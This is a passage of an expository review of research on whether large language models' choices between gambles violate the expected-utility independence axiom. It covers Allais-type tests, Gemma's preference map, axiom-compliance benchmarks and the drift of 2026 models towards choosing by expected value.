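The common-ratio experiment by Itzhak and colleagues made such comparisons, and its results partly support the conjecture. Besides the rise in OpenAI's models, the score of Mistral 7B, an open model, went from 0.03 to 0.29 after training. But that training taught the model to follow instructions and used no human feedback. Without it, Mistral also reached 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated examples. The model may therefore already have had the tendency, and the training may only have taught it how to answer such questions.

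Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases depend more on pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, or on the instruction training that follows. Instruction training had raised the certainty score of one model, T5, from 0.09 to 0.17, but had lowered that of another, OLMo, from 0.00 to −0.13, the reverse of the human pattern. They trained each model on the other's instruction data, using three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models that started from the same pretrained version had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more, at least in these fairly small models.

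The largest study is evidence against the conjecture. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability each model gave to people's answers. In almost every comparison, the pretrained model predicted those answers better than the version with further training. The gap was small but grew with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

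Bini and colleagues count how often a model gives the majority's answer, while Binz and colleagues also penalise a model for giving that answer too confidently, since real people vary. A model could therefore do better on the first measure and worse on the second. But Binz and colleagues found that overconfidence was only part of the explanation, because the further-trained models were also less accurate at picking the most likely human answer. Their collection covers hundreds of experiments, many unrelated to risk, so human feedback could still make answers more human-like for a few choices between gambles, but it is unlikely to do so in general.

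Another possibility is that training makes a model's choices more consistent. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted a range of utility functions to models' choices between pairs of gambles and checked how well the best one predicted new choices. It predicted 70% of Llama 3.1 8B's choices before instruction training and 94% after. For Qwen2.5 7B, it predicted 75% before and 83% after. A model that answers two linked questions at random gives any particular pair of answers only a quarter of the time. If an older model slightly favoured the human pair and a newer one favoured it more consistently, human-like answers would become more common and rational ones rarer, even though both models favoured the same options. Nobody has checked this for the models that Bini and colleagues tested.

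Human feedback also rewards something different from imitation, because raters judge which answer they would like to get from an assistant. Someone who would gamble with their own money may still prefer an assistant that recommends the sure thing. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in experiments, it predicted people better even on new tasks. Training for reasoning, which none of the twelve models had, instead moved models further from human behavior than instruction training did. That fits the newest models' later shift towards choosing by expected value, which the conjecture about human feedback would not have predicted.

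## Gemma 2: preferences over all gambles with the same three prizes

An Allais test uses only four gambles, so a chooser who distorts probabilities can pass it and still violate independence on other gambles. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, over every gamble with the prizes $0, $50 and $100. They made the map to guide changes to the model's internal activations that would make it more or less willing to take risks. They also compared the map with expected utility theory and prospect theory, and concluded that neither theory describes the model's preferences.

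### The probability triangle

You can describe any gamble on three fixed prizes by the chance of the worst prize and the chance of the best, because the middle prize gets the remaining probability. With the worst prize's chance on the horizontal axis and the best prize's on the vertical axis, every gamble is a point in a right-angled triangle. Economists call this the Marschak–Machina triangle, after Jacob Marschak and Mark Machina. The bottom-left corner represents getting the middle prize for certain, the bottom-right corner the worst prize, and the top corner the best. Gambles get better as you move up or to the left.

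Allais's gambles have these positions:

| Option | Chance of nothing (horizontal) | Chance of $5 million (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 0 |
| 1B | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2A | 0.89 | 0 |
| 2B | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Moving from 1A to 1B, or from 2A to 2B, means going 0.01 to the right and 0.10 up, so the two choices are parallel segments with a slope of 10. In both, the chooser decides whether to accept one more percentage point of "nothing" in return for ten more points of $5 million. The sure pair is at the left end of the triangle and the scaled-down pair is at the right end.

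Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem also gives parallel segments. With prizes of nothing, $3,000 and $4,000, the segment for the pair with a sure $3,000 runs from (0, 0) to (0.20, 0.80), and the segment for the scaled-down pair runs from (0.75, 0) to (0.80, 0.20). Both have a slope of 4, but the scaled-down segment is a quarter as long. Because its options are closer together, random errors can look like the common-ratio effect.

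### Why expected utility requires straight, parallel lines

An indifference line joins gambles that a chooser finds equally good, as a contour on a map joins points of equal height. Let p be the chance of the worst prize and q the chance of the best. For an expected-utility maximiser, all the gambles on one line satisfy

p·u(worst) + (1 − p − q)·u(middle) + q·u(best) = k

for some constant k. Solving for q gives

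q = [k − u(middle)] / [u(best) − u(middle)] + p × [u(middle) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(middle)].

This is the equation of a straight line. The constant k appears only in the first term, so lines with different values of k are parallel, with slope [u(middle) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(middle)]. Machina (1990) points out in *Choice Under Uncertainty* that the slope of a single line is then enough to determine the person's preferences over the whole triangle.

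The slope is the number of extra percentage points of chance of the best prize that the chooser needs to accept one extra point of chance of the worst. With Allais's prizes, the slope is 0.25 for someone who maximises expected value, 1.9 for the logarithmic chooser with $50,000, and 25 for the very cautious chooser from the first section. Allais's gambles offer ten extra points of the best prize for one of the worst, so the first two choosers accept both times and the very cautious one refuses both times. An expected-utility maximiser has the same slope everywhere in the triangle, so they can't accept this trade in one part and refuse it in another.

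Straight lines on a preference map are not enough to establish independence, because the lines must also be parallel. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) describes a generalisation of expected utility, called betweenness, that keeps the lines straight but lets their slopes differ.

### Lines that fan out

For someone who gives the Allais answers, the indifference lines have a slope above 10 at the left end of the triangle and below 10 at the right end, so they fan out. For example, a chooser with logarithmic utility and the weighting curve p² has a slope of about 39 halfway along the sure pair and about 4 halfway along the scaled-down pair. The reversed pattern requires lines that get steeper towards the right.

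Machina's explanation is close to Allais's own defence of his choices. In both, the better the prize a person would otherwise have won, the less willing they are to bear risk.

### How Gemma's choices drew the map

Zhu and colleagues adapted a procedure that Takao Noguchi, Adam Sanborn and Neil Stewart had used with people in 2013. The procedure started with one gamble. A computer drew a second gamble at random, with every point in the triangle equally likely, and showed Gemma both in random order. The prompt asked Gemma to answer "A" or "B" without explaining its choice. The computer kept the gamble that Gemma chose, replaced the other with a new random one, and asked again. Each prompt contained only the current pair, so Gemma had no record of its earlier choices.

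After 3,000 choices at temperature 1, Zhu and colleagues plotted how often the sequence was in each part of the triangle. A gamble that Gemma preferred tended to be chosen several times in a row, so the sequence was near it more often.

This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, had the idea of letting a person's choices drive the sampler. Suppose every gamble x has a strength π(x), and the chooser takes x over y with probability

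π(x) / [π(x) + π(y)].

Psychologists call this Luce's choice rule. A gamble with three times the strength of its rival wins 75% of the time. In the long run, the sequence spends time at each gamble in proportion to its strength. To see why, suppose the shares of time are already proportional to strength. The sequence then moves from y to x at a rate proportional to π(y)π(x) / [π(x) + π(y)], and from x to y at the same rate, so the shares don't change.

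Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on people who had learned to recognise fish from an imaginary fish farm by their height. The samples matched the average height well but tended to overstate how much the heights varied.

Expected utility predicts that the contours of Gemma's map are straight and parallel. The logistic chooser from the second section follows Luce's rule, with a strength that depends only on a gamble's expected utility, so gambles on the same indifference line have the same strength.

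The prediction holds without Luce's rule, as long as the chance of choosing one gamble over another is some function of their two expected utilities. Two gambles with equal expected utility then gain and lose time at the same rates, so the map has the same height at both. Curved or non-parallel contours would be evidence against any expected-utility chooser with this kind of noise.

### Why neither theory seemed to fit

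Zhu and colleagues describe Gemma's map as having "more nuanced and structured contours" than a second map, which they made by asking the model what it would pay for each gamble. They compared the first map with the triangle that each theory predicts. Expected utility predicts straight, parallel lines. For prospect theory, they used a value function that raises each prize to the power 0.88 and a weighting curve with γ = 0.52, and they describe the resulting lines as fanning out. They report that Gemma's map resembled neither triangle.

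Zhu and colleagues made this comparison by eye. They report no slopes for Gemma's contours, no measure of how well either theory fits, and no test of whether the contours are parallel. They also don't say whether the contours fan out, as the human pattern requires, or fan in. The map is therefore some evidence that Gemma violates independence, but it doesn't show in which direction.

The conclusion about expected utility is the easier one to defend, because no choice of utility function can bend the lines or make their slopes differ. Prospect theory is more flexible, and a comparison with one pair of parameters can't rule it out. The slope of a prospect-theory line at any point is

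[v(50) / (v(100) − v(50))] × w′(1 − p) / w′(q),

where w′ is the steepness of the weighting curve. With the power 0.88, the first factor is 1.19. The table gives the resulting price for gambles with a 10% chance of $100, using four values of γ.

| Chance of $0 | No distortion (γ = 1) | Zhu and colleagues (γ = 0.52) | Tversky and Kahneman (γ = 0.61) | Opposite distortion (γ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
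| 10% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With γ = 0.52, the lines flatten from the left to the middle but steepen again towards the right. This chooser would refuse small trades of one point for one at 10%, accept them at 50% and refuse them at 90%. An Allais-type test would give the human pattern when comparing the left with the middle, and the reverse when comparing the middle with the right.

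With γ = 1.5, the lines are steepest in the middle instead of flattest. Ross and colleagues reported a distortion in that direction for GPT-4, so it was an obvious candidate for Gemma. Zhu and colleagues have shown at most that Gemma's choices don't look like those prospect theory predicts with roughly human parameters.

A better test could use the existing 3,000 choices. With three prizes, an expected-utility chooser with logistic noise has only two unknowns, the utilities of the worst and best prizes relative to the middle one. A standard regression could estimate both, and their ratio would be the slope. Adding terms that let the slope vary across the triangle would then show whether and where independence fails.

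### What the map can miss

The map is least reliable around the gambles that matter most for the Allais paradox. Option 1A is a corner of the triangle, 2A lies on the bottom edge and 2B on the sloping edge, but the sampler drew nearly all its gambles from the interior. A random draw has a one in 10,000 chance of giving the middle prize a probability of at least 99%, so 3,000 draws would produce fewer than one such gamble on average.

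After reviewing many experiments on people in 1994, David Harless and Colin Camerer concluded that expected utility is the right model when all the gambles lie inside the triangle, but not when some lie on its edges. So a strong certainty effect in Gemma could be almost invisible on the map.

Zhu and colleagues also smoothed the samples with a kernel of width 0.09, which blurs differences as small as the one percentage point between 1A and 1B. The smoothing could also bend the contours, because a kernel of this type spreads each sample more widely in the middle of the triangle than near the corners. Even a perfect expected-utility chooser would therefore have slightly curved contours.

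Varying tastes, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, could also curve the contours. Each momentary taste has straight, parallel contours, but a mixture of tastes generally doesn't. This possibility is hard to dismiss for a language model, which may answer like many people instead of one. It could satisfy independence in each answer and still produce a map that appears to violate it.

The sampler would also produce a map if Gemma's preferences were cyclic. If Gemma preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the sequence would still settle into some distribution, and the plot would not reveal the cycle. Luce's rule can be checked separately, because it implies that the odds between two options stay the same when a third becomes available. (This condition is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it is different from the independence axiom.) *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language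 Models* (2026) describes such a test, in which the third option is worse than both others on average payoff and risk. The paper also locates indifference directly, by moving along a path from a better option to a worse one until the odds against a reference option are even. Researchers could trace Gemma's indifference lines this way without smoothing, since they can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" from an open model.

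Asking Gemma for prices gave a noticeably different preference map from asking it for choices. Part of the difference may come from the pricing question, which gave the model $100 and asked the most it would pay to play. That amount isn't quite the same as the sure amount it would accept instead of the gamble. But people's choices and prices often disagree too. Machina writes that economists tend to infer from such disagreements that the underlying preferences are inconsistent, while psychologists tend to infer that choosing and pricing are separate processes. On the psychologists' reading, Gemma has no single preference map for the independence axiom to describe.

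The smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct took the riskier option every time in four standard test gambles. One offered an 80% chance of losing $4,000 or a sure loss of $3,000, and there the gamble is worse on average. In the one prompt that Zhu and colleagues print for these tests, the gamble is option A, so a tendency to answer "A" could explain the result. Either way, the result doesn't support extending the 9B model's map to other models, even within the same family.

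The instruction not to explain the choice may matter even more. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that models choose between gambles almost completely rationally, by expected value, when they write out their reasoning first. Without that step, their choices are noisy and sometimes ignore the probabilities. Gemma's map describes only choices made without written reasoning. The sampler would probably fail if the model reasoned first, because a model that always took the gamble with the higher expected value would move towards a guaranteed $100 and hardly ever away from it, leaving most of the triangle blank.

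## Scoring models for compliance with the axioms

Mapping Gemma's preferences took 3,000 answers and did not settle the direction of any violation. Two other groups of researchers used a quicker method, giving models a set of tests and reporting how often they obeyed each axiom. In a 2025 preprint, Puutio and Do report that four models violated independence 36% of the time on average. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that models obey the axioms more often when they write out their reasoning first. Neither result cleanly measures the Allais paradox, because the first mixes preference with noise and the second comes partly from a test that cannot detect the Allais pattern.

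### What a violation rate of 36% could mean

Puutio and Do gave Allais-type gambles to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, a smaller GPT model and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also tested whether the models chose consistently between earlier and later payments, changed their answers when the same outcomes appeared as gains or losses, and cooperated in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, when betrayal can no longer bring retaliation. The models produced 1,600 answers. If these were split evenly, each model gave 100 answers per test, or 50 Allais pairs if each choice took a separate answer. With 50 pairs, a 36% result for a single model would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

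Noise alone could produce the whole 36% violation rate. A model that answers at random violates independence in half of all pairs. A model whose underlying preference is the same in both choices of a pair, but who picks the preferred option only 76% of the time in each, violates the axiom in 36% of pairs if its errors are independent.

The direction of the violations would help separate noise from preference. In Allais's own problem, simple noise splits the violations evenly, 18% safe-risky and 18% risky-safe, while a human-like preference would put most of them in the first group. The abstract reports only the total. If both choices came in one conversation, the model could have matched its second answer to its first, so a rate of 36% would be harder to attribute to independent errors.

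The average could also hide large differences between the models. One model that violated the axiom in 99% of pairs and three that each did so in 15% would average 36%. GPT-4o may well have a low rate, since another study found that it valued gambles at almost exactly their expected value.

Puutio and Do say that the rates closely mirror human laboratory data. For independence, this is a weak claim, because human rates vary so much that almost any rate would look human. In the experiments in the second section, the rate of violations in both directions combined ranges from 8% (Dutch students playing for small real prizes) to 59% (one version of Baillon and colleagues' experiment).

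The other three tests had average violation rates of 34%, 33% and 32%. The rates on four such different tests might be similar because the models were about equally careless throughout, or by chance. Puutio and Do instead favour the explanation that irrationality emerges from training a model to predict the next token. All four models had that training, so similar scores can't show that it was the cause. Itzhak and colleagues' results are mixed. The original davinci, trained only to predict the next token, showed no certainty effect, but the untuned Mistral 7B did when the prompt included a few examples.

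### Tests of four axioms

Tak and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized open models: Qwen3 4B and 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Olmo 3 7B. They could turn written reasoning on and off in Qwen3, and they compared the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with the ordinary instruction-trained one. The models always gave their most likely answer, which removes sampling noise. The four tests cover the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, with ranking tested separately as completeness and transitivity.

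| Axiom | What the model had to choose | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same two options twice, in swapped order | A different choice the second time, or a refusal to compare |
| Transitivity | Each pair from a set of three options, including moral dilemmas | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a chance p of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points | More than one switch between the options |
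| Independence | Two options, then the same two options each mixed with a third | A preference that the mixing reverses |

The model could reply "A", "B" or "Indifferent", and its score on each axiom was the share of tests it passed. Models that reasoned first scored higher in every family. Tak and colleagues show the scores for each axiom in a chart, without percentages. They conclude that using models without written reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", because these models often fail basic requirements of rationality.

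Other parts of the study support this conclusion. When the models answered without reasoning, their willingness to gamble often barely changed as the gamble became more attractive. In another test, with coin flips that could win or lose money, several of these models accepted the bet more often as the possible loss grew. Those models misunderstood the question, and a model that doesn't understand a gamble will eventually break any axiom.

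A model can violate continuity and still pass the continuity test. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that continuity conditions have no content when there are only finitely many options. In the $20 question, for example, someone might be so afraid of ending up with $10 that they take the sure $20 however small the risk. This person violates continuity, because no probability short of certainty makes the two options equally good. But they pass the test because they switch only once, between 95% and 100%. The test actually measures whether the model responds to better odds in a sensible order.

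### An independence test that Allais choosers pass

Tak and colleagues give one example of their independence test. The prompt tells the model that its goal is to maximise its monetary gain, and then offers two options:

- a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10
- a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10

The underlying choice is between $30 and $20, and each has been mixed with the same $10. Under expected utility, the first option is better if

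0.67u(30) + 0.33u(10) > 0.67u(20) + 0.33u(10),

and this simplifies to u(30) > u(20). Everyone who prefers more money to less satisfies this condition.

A chooser with the Allais pattern passes too. In the formula with probability weights, the first option is worth v(10) + w(0.67)[v(30) − v(10)] and the second is worth v(10) + w(0.67)[v(20) − v(10)]. The weight is the same in both, so the first option is worth more under any weighting curve that gives a 67% chance some weight. For example, the curve p², which produces the Allais pattern in Allais's own problem, gives it a weight of 0.45. This lowers the value of both options without changing their order.

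The first option is dominant, meaning that it pays at least as much as the alternative whatever happens, and sometimes more. The question therefore tests monotonicity, the requirement that a chooser never prefer a dominated gamble. Dembo and colleagues treated monotonicity separately from independence, and their subjects violated monotonicity far more.

The instruction to maximise gain is a second problem, and it affects the whole independence test. Even if another question offered a real trade-off between a larger prize and a better chance of winning, a model that followed the instruction would choose the gamble with the higher expected value, and choices made that way always satisfy independence. Tak and colleagues say they gave the instruction because they needed to know which gamble was better before mixing each with a third. The axiom concerns only which gamble the model prefers, so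 an experimenter can ask for that preference, mix both gambles with the third, and ask again.

A low score on this test still shows that a model misread the gambles or ignored its instructions. A high score shows that the model can follow both, but not that it avoids the Allais pattern. If only one question in ten can reveal the pattern, a model that shows it on each of those questions can still score 90%. Andrews cites the study for "widespread violations" of the four axioms that become rarer with reasoning. That is a fair summary of the scores, but the independence scores don't measure Allais-type preferences.

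### What written reasoning changes

A model could violate an axiom for reasons that have nothing to do with risk, as an example from Tak and colleagues shows. They asked Qwen3 8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, without telling it to maximise anything. In its reasoning, the model wrote that $30 is more, but then that it was an AI and could not receive money. It questioned what the user was testing and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was still $30. If a model did answer "Indifferent" after such reasoning, and then preferred a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, it would violate the independence axiom because of doubt in its reasoning about whether the question applied to it.

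Tak and colleagues' separate test of risk attitudes is more useful evidence of how reasoning affects choices, because it didn't impose a goal on the model. The model chose between a sure sum of $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning and an expected value 5% to 15% above or below the sure sum. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at the point where their expected values were equal.

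To describe probability distortion, they fitted a weighting curve that the economist Drazen Prelec devised,

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α],

along with a utility function that raises each prize to a power ρ. When α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. Qwen3's curve was close to that, and its ρ was about 1, so it valued gambles at roughly their expected value. A model that chooses this way takes the riskier option in both of Allais's pairs and satisfies independence.

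An ordinary human distortion would have been visible in Qwen3's choices, since the human curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated gives a 70% chance a weight of 53%. But Allais's problem depends on the steps from 10% to 11% and from 99% to 100%, and the test included no gambles near either step. A model could treat probabilities accurately between 30% and 70% and still give certainty extra weight.

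In a study of emotion, Tak and colleagues made the models act afraid in two ways, by prompting them to and by adding a "fear" direction to their internal activations. With the prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B almost never gambled. Someone who always refuses to gamble passes every Allais test, because they choose the safe option both times. But the model's fitted weighting curve became strongly convex, so even high probabilities got little weight.

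When α is 1, Prelec's formula reduces to p^β, and β = 2 gives the p² curve that produced the Allais pattern in the first section. A value of α below 1 also produces the common-ratio effect. Tak and colleagues report a large β and an α below 1 for the model given fear prompts, even when the wording was milder. Taken at face value, these estimates predict that the model would commit both violations seen in humans when the prizes are large enough for it to choose a risky option. Yet emotional prompts lowered the model's score on the axioms only modestly. One reason may be that the score included few or no questions where distorting the probabilities could change the answer.

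Curve fits are unreliable when a language model almost never gambles, as Tak and colleagues acknowledge for the larger Qwen3, whose choices they could not fit at all. The prediction would be easy to check with a real Allais pair.

Models that reason more are also more consistent in tests that don't give them a goal. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, models' choices and prices disagreed less often at the highest reasoning settings, but some disagreements remained. Reasoning seems to remove careless errors more reliably than other inconsistencies in how a model values gambles.

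### Checking the order of the options

In Tak and colleagues' test of attitudes to unknown odds, most models strongly preferred an urn with known contents. Olmo 3 Instruct largely followed the order in which the options appeared. Because that order was random, it chose each urn about equally often and at first appeared neutral.

Researchers disagree about what such order effects mean. Tak and colleagues count a choice that changes with the order as a violation of completeness. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models use order to express indifference. When a question forces a choice, a model with no preference may answer "A" in both orders or "B" in both. Averaging the answers across the two orders turns this pattern into a 50–50 split, and it made the fitted utility functions much better at predicting new choices. The pattern was rarer in larger models, though it persisted in some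 of the most advanced ones.

Better prediction is good evidence that averaging is the right way to handle the data, but weaker evidence that the models are expressing anything, since a meaningless bias towards one letter would also matter most when a model has no strong preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which tested twelve models in July 2026, similarly found that moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it, but that this affected its choices only when it was nearly indifferent.

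An Allais test is especially vulnerable to order bias because it works best when the model is close to indifference. Suppose a model slightly prefers the safer option, by 0.2 on the log-odds scale, and has a bias of 1.0 towards whichever option comes first. It takes the safer option 77% of the time when that option comes first and 31% when it comes second. An experimenter who lists the safer option first in the sure pair and second in the scaled-down pair will see a large drop and report the Allais pattern. The majority choice also switches, which meets the strong test. But the model's preference is the same in both pairs, and averaged over both orders, it would take the safer option about 54% of the time in each.

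### Questions that can reveal a violation

To detect the Allais pattern, a test has to offer a trade-off between the size of a prize and the chance of winning it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment with human subjects, does this with three linked questions built from a sure prize M, a larger prize H, a winning probability p and a scaling factor r. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers for everything except M, the questions are as follows.

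| Question | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M for certain | 80% chance of $4,000 |
| 2 | M for certain | 20% chance of $4,000, 75% chance of M, 5% chance of nothing |
| 3 | 25% chance of M | 20% chance of $4,000 |

Comparing questions 1 and 3 tests the common-ratio effect, because question 3 cuts both winning probabilities to a quarter of their values in question 1. Comparing questions 2 and 3 tests the common-consequence effect, because question 3 replaces the 75% chance of M that both options share with a 75% chance of nothing. Someone who maximizes expected utility would make the same choice in all three questions.

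Question 2 also helps control for noise. The utility gap between its two options is the same as in question 3, so errors that depend on the size of the gap are equally common in both questions. The gap in question 1 is four times as large.

The choice of M matters as much as the structure. The next table gives the value of M above which each of three choosers takes the safer option. The third chooser follows prospect theory, with the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 (a power of 0.88 for prizes and γ = 0.61 for the weighting curve).

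| Chooser | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Expected utility, with the square root of the prize | $2,560 | $2,560 | $2,560 |
| Prospect theory | $2,270 | $2,060 | $3,530 |

Kahneman and Tversky's $3,000 prize falls between the third chooser's limits, so that chooser answers safe, safe and risky, and shows both effects. A $2,000 prize would produce three risky answers and a $3,600 prize three safe ones, and neither would reveal a violation. If a model values gambles at nearly their expected value, even $3,000 may not reveal a violation. If its limits were $3,100 in question 1 and $3,250 in question 3, it would take the riskier option in both questions at $3,000, and only a prize between the two limits would reveal the difference.

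An experimenter can find where a model is indifferent by changing M in small steps, much as Tak and colleagues changed the probability in their continuity test, and then compare the switching points. Doing this for all three questions with 11 values of M, both option orders and 50 fresh conversations for each combination would take 3,300 answers, slightly more than Gemma's map took.

Repeated sampling matters because a single answer doesn't show how strong a preference is. Models that choose the safer option 51% and 99% of the time give the same answer if they always return their most likely choice. The standard error of the estimated share is at most 16 percentage points with ten samples per question and 5 with 100. For open models, the experimenter can read the probabilities directly, without sampling.

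The prompt should not impose a goal, but it must give the model some reason to choose, or the model may get stuck on being unable to receive money. Andrews suggests assigning a role and keeping it the same across the questions being tested for consistency. A prompt could ask the model to choose as a household saver, which leaves it to decide how much risk such a saver should take.

Questions with an obviously better option still belong in the test as controls. If a model fails one, its answers to the harder questions are weak evidence of its preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* includes "easy" questions in which one gamble is better in every respect or has a much higher expected value, and keeps them separate from its common-ratio and common-consequence questions. The LessWrong experiment on choices and prices included eight dominance checks alongside its 28 pairs of gambles. Tak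 and colleagues' question about $30 and $20 would also make a good control.

### Turning answers into a score

Counting violations is the simplest way to score a language model's answers, but it treats every inconsistent pair as equally serious. Researchers who study transitivity have moved towards testing whether a language model's choice probabilities fit a precise statistical model. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) compared such statistical models on ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Most versions satisfied transitivity, and only versions with chat or instruction training violated it.

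*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas, using a weak standard and a strict one. The weak standard required a model's majority choices to fit a single ranking, and 60% of the 60 model-set pairs met it. The strict standard also required the model to choose the higher-ranked option at least nine times in ten, and only 13% of the pairs met it. GPT-5.2 did best, but it met the weak standard on only 10 of the 12 sets and the strict one on six. The results also changed with the order of the options.

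Compliance with independence could be scored by a similar pair of standards. The weak standard would require the majority's choice to stay on the same side in linked questions, as in the strong test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend for human data. The strict standard would also set a minimum for how firmly the model holds that choice.

Correcting for noise requires an assumption about what the noise is like. The usual assumption, that inconsistent answers are random errors around a single ranking, may be wrong for language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested it using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. All the models violated the condition to a significant degree, even with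 the prompt and the order of the options held fixed, and random error around a single ranking could not account for the violations. Several rankings predicted the models' choices better than one.

This makes the 36% that Puutio and Do report harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a cautious ranking and a bold one, each satisfying independence, and picks between them at random with equal probability for each answer. Half of all Allais pairs will then violate the axiom, evenly in both directions. Such a model could be said to have two stable preferences or none, depending partly on the definition, but it gives no special weight to certainty.

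*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models violate the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition from the independence axiom. Luce's rule implies this condition, under which adding a third option does not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. In the paper, adding a strictly worse investment to a choice between two others changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two, though the ranking was mostly stable. These results are not evidence of an Allais effect, because a chooser who weights each outcome by the square of its probability and picks by Luce's rule satisfies this condition but violates the independence axiom.

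A failed Allais pair may violate an axiom other than independence. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes a 1986 explanation by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who dropped the assumption that a person can always compare two options. Someone who can't rank a sure million against a gamble may choose on some other ground, and the Allais answers then don't violate independence. Benchmarks that score every failed Allais pair as a violation of independence rule out this explanation without testing it.

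Andrews' approach avoids having to attribute violations to particular axioms, because the researcher tests whether any utility function fits the whole set of answers. When the probabilities are stated, each choice between gambles gives one inequality in the utilities of the prizes, as in Allais's problem, and a computer can quickly check whether any utilities satisfy all the inequalities. If some do, no further test on the same answers can show that the model violates expected utility. If none do, the researcher can measure how far the answers are from the nearest set that fits, which gives a graded score. Researchers can also use the method to identify uninformative questions before running them. The choice between chances of $30 and $20 adds only the inequality u(30) > u(20), which rules out only a chooser who prefers less money.

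Andrews proposes using such scores to train models as well as to test them, but warns that consistency places no limit on a model's preferences. For example, the chooser from the GPT-4 section who takes a guaranteed dollar over a 99% chance of a million dollars would get a perfect score.

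## Models of 2026: choice by expected value

Most of the leading models of 2026 choose between simple gambles by comparing their expected values. A chooser who does this consistently cannot violate the independence axiom. The main evidence comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It found that newer models were closer to risk neutrality than older ones and changed their answers less when the wording changed. But every gamble in the benchmark has even odds, so the results cannot show whether a model would pass an Allais test.

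### The price of a coin toss

In the central test, a model chooses between a sure amount of tokens, which are points in an imaginary game, and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, gave the model each of the eleven choices 50 times, and fitted a curve to how often it chose the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the model treats as equal in value to the gamble, measured as the point where the curve crosses 50%.

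Among OpenAI's full-sized models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular among smaller models, with GPT-4.1 mini at 10.02 and the later GPT-5.4 nano at 7.06. But all sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a token of risk neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues count a certainty equivalent of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble is worth 10 tokens. The sure payments were whole numbers, so if a model gambles when offered 9 tokens and accepts 10, its fitted curve crosses 50% about halfway between them. A model that chose each option half the time when offered 10 would have a certainty equivalent of 10, and one that gambled would have a certainty equivalent of about 10.5. GPT-5.6 must therefore have taken the sure payment when the two options were worth the same.

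The newer models' answers were also more stable. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 kept almost exactly the same certainty equivalent when the researchers reworded the prompt, added irrelevant sentences or swapped the options. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent moved by 0.95 tokens when they swapped the options, and by 1.46 when they showed the sure amounts together instead of separately. The paper describes Opus 5 in one sentence as "substantially more stable" than the others, but these figures measure variation, so Opus 5 was actually less stable.

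Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends have one cause. A model that calculates the expected value and acts on it gets the same answer however the question is worded. Results from the early models support this. Those models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts at once or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

Older models could already calculate expected values. Two AI judges coded 13,538 replies in which a model passed up the option with the higher expected value. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies and rarely got it wrong. The older ones more often gave the story around the gamble more weight than the expected value. The share of replies in which the model ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A written explanation may not show what produced an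 answer, but the models' choices changed in the same direction.

### Why expected-value maximisers pass Allais tests

Expected value is a probability-weighted average, so mixing a gamble with another one averages their expected values:

E[αL + (1 − α)N] = αE[L] + (1 − α)E[N].

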